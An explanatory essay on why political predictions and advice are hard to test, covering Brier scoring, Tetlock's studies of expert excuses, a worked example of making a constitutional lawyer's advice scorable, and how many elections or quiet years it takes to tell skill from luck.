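# Why predictions and advice about politics and society are hard to test

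## What it takes to test a prediction, and what politics lacks

Political forecasting means estimating how elections, laws, wars and social changes will turn out. Much of it reaches governments, parties, companies and voters as advice. A consultant who recommends a second parliamentary chamber is predicting what that chamber would do, and an economist who recommends a higher minimum wage is predicting how employers would respond. The statistical tools for checking forecasts come largely from meteorology, where forecasters have long put numbers on their uncertainty and seen the result the next day. The same tools work in politics, but there are usually too few results to use them on.

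A *forecast*, in the strict sense, gives a probability or a range for an outcome not yet known. "There is a 70% chance that the government loses a confidence vote before 1 July" is a forecast, but "The government will probably fall" is too loose to count. The *horizon* is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome. The *base rate* is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. If 6 of a country's last 20 minority governments fell within a year, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else should start from that figure.

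### Scoring two forecasters

The usual yardstick comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squaring it, and averaging over all the questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, total certainty in the wrong answer every time earns 1, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2; his figures below are halved to match the modern scale.)

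Here are two invented forecasters on three invented questions.

| Question | Outcome | Ines | Her penalty | Paul | His penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the governing party lose its majority in June? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will parliament pass the pension bill this year? | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Will the two neighbours sign a border treaty this year? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
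| **Brier score** | | | **0.29** | | **0.23** |

Paul scores better, although his forecasts all stayed close to 50%. Ines did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. But the ranking depends entirely on the pension bill. If it had passed, Ines would have scored 0.02 and Paul 0.16, and she would have looked like an exceptional forecaster.

The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. Someone who answers every question with the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated in the long run but does not discriminate at all. Ines discriminated better than Paul, giving 80% to the event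 that happened and an average of 50% to the two that did not, compared with his 60% and 50%, but she lost because she was overconfident.

The base rate is also the benchmark for judging a forecaster's score. Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts, covering a period in which it rained three times. They scored about 0.10. Saying "30%" every time would have scored a worse 0.21, so the forecaster plainly knew something about which days would be wet. Without such a comparison, a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. In politics, it is similarly easy to predict that Switzerland will have no coup next year.

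Brier was also worried about gaming. A forecaster may find it easier to work out what pleases the scoring system than to work out the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call a score *proper* if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they actually believe. The Brier score passes, and the proof is one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and announces p. Her expected penalty is

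q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what she announces, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when p = q. If she believes the probability is 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 for announcing 70% and 0.30 for announcing 100%. The squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain gap between probability and outcome, her average penalty would be 0.42 for announcing 70% and only 0.30 for announcing 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating.

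The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose a war breaks out that one analyst had put at 1% and another at 0.1%. Their Brier penalties are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore matters to anyone who cares mostly about rare disasters.

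### The weather forecaster and the constitutional adviser

Weather forecasting shows how predictions can be tested when results are plentiful. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million rain forecasts from three American providers, covering 734 stations over two years. With that much data they could detect quite small errors. In the warm half of the year, the National Weather Service's three-day forecasts gave rain an average chance of 16%, and it rained 22% of the time. They could also measure calibration separately from the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. At longer horizons calibration hardly changed, but the forecasters' ability to tell wet days from dry ones declined. In the cool season the Weather Service's Brier score rose from 0.090 one day ahead to 0.114 three days ahead. Always forecasting the base rate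 would have scored about 0.17.

Suppose an adviser helps a country write a new constitution and says there is an 80% chance that it will still be in force in twenty years. That is a reasonable period to ask about, since Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. Over those twenty years, the adviser gets one result, and may have retired before it arrives, while a weather forecaster who makes daily forecasts for a single station gets more than 7,000.

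She can draw on history. The Comparative Constitutions Project had catalogued more than 900 national constitutions since 1789, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Government Professor Launches Google Constitutions Website at U.N. General Assembly* (2013). Elkins and his co-authors used historical data of this kind to argue that some design choices substantially lower the risk of an early end. But it is hard to decide which of the 900 resemble her case. Jones's *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025) found that the 95 constitutions of Western Europe, the United States and Canada lasted 43 years on average, and the 289 of Latin America and the Caribbean about 15. Even within one country the past may be a poor guide. Spain's eleven constitutions from before the Second World War averaged 12 years, and its two since then 29. None of the 25 countries in Jones's Western group has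 written a new constitution this century, so an adviser working there today has no recent case to learn from.

### Three obstacles

Political predictions are hard to test because of three obstacles, which can occur separately. The one people tend to mention is having to wait.

Outcomes may come late. An actuary who forecasts how many of today's thirty-year-olds will reach ninety must wait sixty years, but will then have a very large number of outcomes to test the forecast against.

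Politics may offer few independent cases. A national election gives a result overnight, but most countries hold one only every few years. Cases can also be related, so each new one adds less information. The fall of the Berlin Wall led to a burst of constitution-writing in Eastern Europe, and an adviser who was right about one of those countries was more likely to be right about the others. Rain forecasts have the same weakness, since one storm can wet many stations, but there are millions of forecasts, so enough information remains even after allowing for the overlap.

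We also observe only one course of history. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates on an economist's advice, and inflation falls. Her forecast that inflation would fall is easy to check, but her claim that it would otherwise have stayed high is not, because nobody saw what would have happened without the increase, and waiting longer will not reveal it. Weather forecasters do not have this problem because they only have to predict what will happen, while an adviser's job is mostly to compare options.

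Someone advising on a constitution waits a long time for results, has few cases to learn from, and can't see what would have happened under different advice. A campaign strategist gets results quickly but still has few elections to learn from and can't see how the other strategy would have done.

### When experience produces skill

Clients who have no score to judge an adviser by usually rely on her experience. They assume that if she has advised on constitutions for thirty years, she must know what she is doing. Whether she does depends on the kind of experience she had. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure, set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) names two conditions for genuine skill.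 The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot an infant with a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Weather forecasters also do well. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities using their own judgment.

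Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasting, along with predicting the price of individual stocks, as approximately a "zero-validity" environment, meaning one with no usable cues. Their main evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts. By their account, it found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task itself is impossible. As an illustration, they argue that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

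That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Experts who get almost no usable feedback would fail at long-range prediction whether or not there were cues to learn, so their failure doesn't show that there are no cues. Kahneman and Klein allow that weak regularities sometimes support a formula that beats chance where human intuition does not. It is safer to conclude that years in a job are poor evidence of skill at any task where people never learned whether they were right.

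The same adviser may well be skilled at other tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal among professionals. An analyst of a foreign conflict gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, grows confident, and carries that confidence over to long-term judgments, where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Neither she nor her client can tell from her confidence which judgments she is skilled at making.

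Abundant feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls a learning environment *kind* if the setting in which a person learns matches the one in which she applies the lesson, apart from random noise, and *wicked* if the two differ systematically. Its best example is an early twentieth-century physician famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms appeared. His diagnoses always proved right because he felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease himself.

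Wicked environments are easy to imagine in politics. A party leadership might predict that a candidate will win, send her money and volunteers, and then count her victory as proof of its judgment. An adviser who sees only the reforms that governments adopted never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Another who learned the trade in new democracies in the 1990s may now be advising an old one without noticing that the lessons no longer apply. More cases of the same kind may not help any of these people, so a wicked environment is a different problem from a shortage of data.

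How well political advisers meet these conditions depends on the task. A party whip who counts heads before each vote has good cues and gets a clear answer within hours, week after week. A pollster has good cues and clear answers, but few of them. A constitutional adviser has cues of unknown quality and almost no feedback.

Campaign advertising is harder to explain, because good feedback exists. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. But political professionals did no better than members of the public when researchers asked both to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Neither group did much better than chance,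 the science magazine Cosmos reported in *No-one is good at judging spin*. Most practitioners may never see a proper test of their own messages, or the messages may contain few cues that anybody could learn.

### Four kinds of adviser

Human experts are the oldest source of political advice, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply most directly to them. Amateurs now also make predictions in public forecasting tournaments such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, where the organisers score every entry.

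Statistical forecasters replace judgment with a formula fitted to past cases. Their great advantage is consistency. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, comparing formulas with human judges. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and stable conditions, and constitutional reform is short of all three.

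A *prediction market* is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract can be read as the probability of the event. For example, a price of 62 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the government falls implies about a 62% chance that it will fall. The market pools what many traders know and gives them a reason to be careful. But they too find out whether they were right only when the event is settled.

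AI systems, mainly language models, are the newest of the four. These models have learned from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions about a coup or a pension reform as readily as questions on any other subject. They can produce ten thousand forecasts in an afternoon, but checking those forecasts still means waiting for the elections and treaties they concern.

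## Turning advice into a claim that can be scored

Waiting for an outcome is only useful if someone decided beforehand what would count as being right, which is unusual for political advice. For example, the claim "The reform will damage trust in politics" gives no date, no measure of trust and no amount of damage. Ten years later, the person who made it and her critics can look at the same country and both believe they were right.

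Question writers check for this with the *clairvoyance test*. They imagine a judge who can see the whole future, including private conversations, but can't ask the adviser what she meant. A question passes if that judge could settle it. The judge could settle "Will the government lose a confidence vote before 1 July?" but not "Will trust in politics suffer?", which doesn't specify whose trust or how far it must fall. The journalist Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose long study of experts Kahneman and Klein relied on, wanted somebody to keep public scores for pundits. They wrote in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that it would be hard to find pundits willing to make claims clear enough to pass the test.

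### Why old forecasts teach so little

The obvious way to test long-range advice is to score old predictions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried this with forecasts reaching ten years or more, working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose decisions often rest on such forecasts. He looked for studies that had already scored large collections of forecasts, gathered old forecasts he might score himself, and paid the researchers behind one of the more transparent studies to produce a new study. He learned little from any of this, mainly because of how people had made the forecasts.

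Some forecasts were clear enough that we can measure how far off they were. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. One from 1972 put atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and the true level was about 370.

Others were too vague to score. Somebody predicted in 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another prediction from 1964 was that there would be a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

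Precise wording does not help if nobody collected the right data. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers found two sources to check it against, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Another forecast said 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources had figures for other years. Political forecasts are probably more prone to this problem, since the government they concern may run the statistics office.

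Most of the forecasters also left out how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words are a poor substitute for a stated probability. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. Muehlhauser mentions a case where this vagueness may have done harm. In 1961 the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

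Muehlhauser also had trouble judging how difficult the forecasts were, because he could rarely compare them with a simple alternative, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated non-specialists at the time. The forecasters had little reason to try hard, since they seldom competed on the same questions and often nobody had planned to check the answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who worked on the most prominent long-range studies went back to score the forecasts.

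None of this shows that long-range forecasting fails. Muehlhauser complains that optimists and pessimists both argue from hand-picked examples, either forecasts that look prescient or obvious failures. His own examples are mostly about technology and population, where there is usually something to count, such as cities with a million inhabitants, while "democracy" and "stability" are harder to define.

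### How a failed forecast survives

Even when a forecast is clear and the outcome is known, the forecaster may not accept that she was wrong. Tetlock examined this in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), two studies of professional observers of world politics. In Study 2, specialists made roughly five-year forecasts on questions such as the future of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, and Tetlock went back to them once the outcomes were known.

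Many specialists whose predictions had failed could defend them with plausible arguments. One is what Tetlock calls the "I was almost right" defence. Those who had expected the Communist Party to hold on in Moscow could argue that the coup of August 1991 might have succeeded if the plotters had been better organised. Those who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa could say that President Botha's stroke in 1989 had opened the way for a reformer. Those who had expected Canada to break up could cite the Quebec referendum of 1995, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Specialists who use the "off on timing" defence concede even less. They say that Canada will still break up and that they only got the date wrong.

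Experts were more willing to believe that history had nearly gone another way when this rescued their own forecast. The tendency was strongest among those who scored high on a measure of liking simple explanations and firm conclusions. In Study 1, which dealt with the past, experts had instead rejected stories about how history had nearly turned out differently when those stories threatened their favourite theory. This was again especially true of the high scorers.

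In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock measured how far experts change their minds. The book drew on a larger project in which, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. It borrows two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many small ones and doubt grand theories. Tetlock compared how much each group changed its mind with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that after a wrong forecast, the foxes moved 59% of the required amount and the hedgehogs 19%. Some hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction and became surer of themselves.

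In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, LeCompte reports that after correct forecasts the foxes changed their beliefs by 60% of the required amount and the hedgehogs by 80%. The foxes updated too little, but about equally so whether they had been right or wrong. The hedgehogs made about four times as much of the required change after successes as after failures. Someone who learns that way for thirty years will end up very confident, however often she was wrong.

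### When the excuse is a good one

A well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% is wrong about one time in five, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation for one such failure. It is a bad explanation from someone who said the event was certain, and it becomes less plausible with repeated failures. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten unrelated forecasts at 80%, the chance of six or more failures is below 1%.

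A near miss can also be evidence. A referendum lost by one point suggests that the separatists had a decent chance, and a person who gave them 60% may have judged the situation better than one who gave them 2%. But the same reasoning must apply to everyone, so the person who said 2% should admit to being almost wrong, and a forecaster who blames bad luck for a miss should also ask which of her successes were close. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts often excused their own errors as near misses, but hardly anyone excused a rival's errors that way.

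Usually nobody can measure how near the miss was. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) give the example of Iran in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The best forecasters had thought Iran quite likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but it did not, and no one knows how close it came. Researchers can still test whether accepting the excuse would change the results. Tetlock gave partial credit for the near misses that forecasters claimed, which helped the hedgehogs because they had more misses to excuse. But they caught up with the foxes only under what LeCompte calls "implausibly large adjustments". Tetlock's group later rescored 25-year forecasts, treating some near misses as though the predicted events had happened, and this barely changed the comparison between experts and non-experts.

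A forecaster whose predicted date has passed can fairly say she was "off on timing" if she gives a new date. People can score a revised forecast that Canada will break up by 2040, but nothing could prove her wrong if she says only that it will happen eventually.

Advisers also defend failed predictions by saying they had assumed other things would stay equal, which never happens in world politics. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) accepts this as a reason not to fault theories of international relations for failing to produce refutable forecasts. But it adds that when a theorist enters a high-stakes policy debate, it is reasonable to ask about her *track record*, meaning her past forecasts and their scores. An adviser who knows that her prediction depends on oil prices staying low can say so beforehand. If she mentions oil prices only after being wrong,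 her client can't tell whether the prediction really depended on them.

All these excuses become easier to judge if the adviser commits herself before the result is known. Tetlock calls such a commitment a *reputational bet*. Two people who disagree write down what each expects to see and how much each possible result would change their minds. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate such bets on the issues that divide them, with scorecards to encourage the losers to lower their confidence in their own views as agreed.

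### Rewriting one piece of advice

Suppose a country with proportional representation is about to give extra seats to whichever party wins the most votes. Marta, a constitutional lawyer, advises against it, saying, "This electoral reform will weaken democracy." This example is invented, including all the numbers below.

The first step is to ask Marta what she expects to see if she is right. She makes three predictions, each of which can be turned into a question: one party will win far more seats than its votes justify, it will use those seats to take control of the courts, and outside observers will come to rate the country as less democratic.

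1. Will the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index for 2031 be at least 0.05 lower than its score for 2026? V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes this index every year on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. At the first general election under the new rules, will one party win at least two-thirds of the seats with less than half of the vote? The electoral commission's final results decide.
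3. Will a law take effect by 31 December 2031 that lets the government appoint most of the constitutional court without opposition votes? The official gazette decides.

The clairvoyant judge would still need more detail to score these questions. V-Dem re-estimates earlier years when it publishes a new edition, so the figure for 2026 could change. Marta therefore specifies that both scores must come from the edition published in 2032. She also decides that two parties running on a joint list count as one. If the government cancelled the election, that would be the strongest evidence in her favour, but question 2 as worded would never get an answer. She adds that the answer counts as yes if no election has taken place by the end of 2031.

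In 1988 Tetlock wanted to ask experts whether India would become a nuclear power, but the term was ambiguous because India had already exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear-weapon state. He therefore asked whether India would openly build warheads and conduct demonstration tests.

No wording covers every case, so Marta also needs a rule for disputes. She names one referee, the reform's leading supporter names another, and those two choose a third. If V-Dem has stopped publishing, or somebody contests an answer, the three referees decide by majority vote within sixty days. Both sides agree in advance to accept the result. A question *resolves* when its outcome is settled under rules like these.

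Marta next calculates the base rates. She collects 80 five-year periods from comparable countries that made no such reform. The index fell by 0.05 or more in 12 of them (15%), and a law of the kind in question 3 took effect in 4 (5%). For question 2, she uses 30 elections held elsewhere under similar seat bonuses. In 6 of them (20%), one party won two-thirds of the seats with a minority of the vote.

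She then puts her confidence that the reform will do harm at 70%. For each question she also gives two probabilities, one if she is right about the reform and one if she is wrong. She uses the base rate for the second, because a harmless reform would give her no reason to depart from it. Her forecast is the average of the two, weighted by her confidence. For the index this is 0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 15% = 36%.

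How far a result should then change her mind follows from Bayes' theorem. If c is her confidence beforehand, a the probability of the result if the reform does harm, and b its probability if the reform is harmless, then

new confidence = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b).

Suppose the index does not fall. Marta gave that a 55% chance if she was right and an 85% chance if she was wrong, so her confidence that she is right should now be 0.385 / (0.385 + 0.255), or about 60%.

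| Question | Base rate (used if the reform is harmless) | If the reform does harm | Her forecast | Her confidence after a yes | Her confidence after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Index falls | 15% | 45% | 36% | 88% | 60% |
| 2. Two-thirds of seats on a minority of votes | 20% | 50% | 41% | 85% | 59% |
| 3. Law on court appointments | 5% | 40% | 30% | 95% | 60% |

The last two columns are her reputational bet. A single no should lower her confidence by about ten points. If she reacted like Tetlock's average hedgehog, she would lower it by only two points, or by six if she reacted like his average fox. Because the table is on file, her client can compare her actual change with the ten points.

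She should also say how confident she would be if all three answers were no. If the three results were unrelated, her confidence should fall from 70% to 37%. But a party with two-thirds of the seats finds it much easier to change the rules for the courts, so the results are connected, and three noes are weaker evidence than they would be if the results were unrelated. She writes down 50% as a rough estimate before she knows any of the results.

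Her forecasts can now receive Brier scores and be compared with the base rate. If the index holds up, her 36% forecast receives a penalty of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for a forecast at the base rate of 15%. If the index falls, the penalties are 0.41 and 0.72.

The exercise has already been useful, years before any question resolves. A client who heard "this reform will weaken democracy" might have expected all three things to happen, but Marta thinks each one probably won't. Her advice may still be sound, because tripling the risk of a serious decline is a good reason to reject a reform, but the client heard a different argument.

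### What the precise questions miss

Marta may feel that her three questions don't capture what she meant. Perhaps she was really worried that supporters of small parties would stop believing their votes mattered, and that the resentment would build for twenty years. All three questions could resolve no while that was happening. They could also miss the government taking over the court by pressing judges to retire early, which requires no new law. Marta could also get credit for a decline she did not foresee. If the government jails journalists after a terrorist attack, the index may fall for reasons unrelated to the voting system.

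In their reply to three specialists in world politics, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a "rigor-relevance gap" between what forecasting researchers can offer and what the specialists need. A government would find it somewhat useful to know that Iran has a 30% chance of officially going nuclear next year, but far more useful to know how that chance would change if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened to attack.

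Tetlock and his co-authors also discuss John Maynard Keynes, who attacked the peace terms imposed on Germany in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). Readers have long admired the book for foreseeing German revenge and another war. But Tetlock and his co-authors doubt that even the shrewdest observer in 1919 could have anticipated the rise of the Nazi Party or the policy of appeasement that helped Germany to rearm. If Keynes had had to answer dated questions about parties and treaties, he might have scored badly and still been right about the danger of German revenge and another war. It is also possible that his warning was broad enough to fit many different futures, and that people remember it because one of them came about.

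People who take forecasting seriously have this problem too. Muehlhauser admits that most of the forecasts his colleagues made about their grants were too imprecise to score, partly because the most important factors were almost impossible to state exactly or would have taken too much work to pin down. The amount of work is becoming less of an obstacle. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically writes and resolves large numbers of varied forecasting questions, whereas earlier automated efforts relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices. Marta could use such a system to get fifty draft questions instead of three, but she would still have to decide which of them expressed her worry.

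Another way to narrow the gap is to leave the claim imprecise and appoint a judge to decide later whether it came true. A footnote to the Open Philanthropy version of the review describes this method, in which the forecaster also writes down examples of what would and would not satisfy the claim. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question about whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide the answer, and if they disagreed, a panel of three physicists would vote.

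Marta could add a fourth question, asking whether her three referees will agree in January 2032 that the reform has weakened democracy. This is closer to what she told her client, but her forecast would then be partly about the referees, including whether they will still be willing to serve five years from now. Question 1 has some of the same weakness, because V-Dem builds its index largely from country experts' judgments.

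## How many elections it takes to tell skill from luck

Over three questions, Paul's average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.06 lower than Ines's. Her score was 0.12 lower than his on the first question, 0.45 higher on the second and 0.15 lower on the third. The average of three differences that vary this much is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so a gap of 0.06 gives a client no reason to hire Paul over Ines.

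That 0.2 is the *standard error* of the gap, roughly how far the gap would typically move if both of them answered a fresh set of questions. It equals the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary from one question to the next) divided by the square root of the number of questions, so halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

### Two forecasters and 1,764 questions

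A researcher who wants to compare two forecasters properly has to choose two error rates. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference between forecasters who are equally good. The *power*, usually 80%, is the chance of noticing a real difference of a given size. The number of independent questions needed is then

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here d is the true average gap in Brier score, and σ is the standard deviation of the gap on a single question. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve, for a 5% significance level and 80% power. If d is 0.01 and σ is 0.15, N is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01², or 1,764.

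A forecaster who answered 100 unrelated questions a year would need almost 18 years to answer 1,764. A gap of 0.01 is realistic between two competent people, though it is small, less than half of what the National Weather Service lost by forecasting three days ahead instead of one. A gap of 0.02 would take 441 questions to detect, and a gap of 0.005 would take 7,056.

σ depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. If they give the event probabilities p and q, the difference between their penalties is (p − q)(p + q − 2X), where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The standard deviation of that difference is at most the distance between p and q, and it is close to that maximum when the event has about a 50% chance of happening. A σ of 0.15 therefore fits two people who typically differ by about 15 percentage points on close questions.

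When two forecasters agree more closely, the difference between their scores is less noisy, but the true difference is also smaller. Suppose one always gives the true probability and the other is always off by g. The true difference in their scores is then g², and on evenly balanced questions the formula for the number of questions needed reduces to 7.84/g². An error of 15 percentage points takes about 350 questions to detect, and an error of 5 points takes more than 3,100.

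*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) proves that the difference between two forecasters' average scores estimates how much closer one of them came to the true probabilities, even though nobody ever sees those probabilities. This makes it possible to compare two people who forecast the same questions, though the comparison may be uncertain.

Ranking people also changes how they forecast. MacKay (2025) recalls in *Who has the best probabilities?* that he was leading his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup prediction tournament with a few games left, and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. He noticed that they almost exactly matched the bookmakers' odds, which, it turned out, the head of department had been submitting all along from second place. Someone in second or third place has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope for a lucky result. The Brier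 score rewards honesty only if the prize is proportional to the score, so it doesn't reliably reward honesty when the prize is for coming first.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

A US presidential election produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, but these are not 51 independent tests of a forecaster, because forecasts tend to miss in the same direction across states. As Gelman, Hullman and colleagues note in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020), a candidate who does better than expected in North Dakota will probably do so in South Dakota too.

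The *effective number of observations* is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. It follows from an equation in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, a 2024 paper by the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood. Suppose a forecaster has the same chance of being right in each of N states, and ρ is the correlation between any two of those results. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the forecaster is always right or wrong in both together. After one election, the variance (the squared standard error) of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

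σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ

With n independent results it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 50 states and a correlation of 0.2, n is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. Adding more places shrinks σ²(1 − ρ)/N but doesn't change σ²ρ, so n can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

| Results per election | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 states | 50 | 34 | 14 | 4.6 |
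| 435 House districts | 435 | 81 | 19 | 4.95 |
| 3,000 counties | 3,000 | 97 | 19.9 | 4.99 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between races, which would be hard to notice in the data, removes four-fifths of the information in 435 House races. If two presidential forecasters differed by 0.01 in Brier score and the correlation were 0.2, it would take about 380 elections, or 1,500 years, to get as much information as the 1,764 independent questions needed to tell them apart. This calculation should use the correlation between the differences in the two forecasters' scores on each question. That correlation may be lower than the one between the results, because an error that both forecasters make partly cancels out.

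Real elections are more complicated than the formula assumes. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) models American district races in blocks, where national issues shift every race a little and a state's own ballot measures shift the races in that state by more. Grimmer and colleagues give reasons to expect elections to provide even less information than their equation implies. Many states are so safe that calling them correctly is no evidence of skill, and forecast errors are probably more correlated among counties than among states. A forecaster can also do better than a rival on average across the states but worse at predicting who becomes president, because a few large, close states decide the presidency.

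Repeating a forecast every day adds even less evidence. FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Nate Silver founded, published a calibration graph built on hundreds of thousands of election predictions. Gelman and colleagues point out that these included a forecast for every state on every available date, so they covered far fewer races, held in only a few election years. They also show that small samples reveal little about calibration. If someone gives 70% to each of ten independent events, any success rate from about 50% to 90% is compatible with perfect calibration.

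### Counting quiet years

Rare events are harder still, because almost every observation is a year in which nothing happened. Suppose two analysts disagree about the risk of war between two neighbouring countries. Ana puts it at 1% a year and Ben at 2%. A year of peace has a 99% chance if Ana is right and a 98% chance if Ben is, so each one multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Starting from even odds, the number of quiet years needed to favour Ana by 20 to 1 is

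ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 295

Even 295 years is optimistic, because if Ana is right, there is only about a 5% chance of going that long without a war. Each war halves the odds in her favour, which cancels the evidence from about 68 quiet years. Allowing for wars, the evidence would take about 960 years on average to reach 20 to 1. Yet the difference matters to a government now, because Ben's figure doubles the expected losses from war.

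The analysts could instead give forecasts for 50 pairs of neighbours, which would add up to 295 quiet years in about six calendar years. But this would test only whether they are right about the average pair. A single large war could also involve many of the pairs at once.

### Waiting for a forecaster to beat a coin

Presidential forecasters usually give the favourite much more than a 2% chance, so each election is more informative than a quiet year. Grimmer and colleagues calculate how many elections must pass before a good forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners than a pundit who guesses by flipping a coin. To make the forecaster's task as easy as they can, they assume that the forecaster has a fixed chance of calling each winner correctly, that the pundit can't see the forecasts, and that successive elections are independent.

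| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

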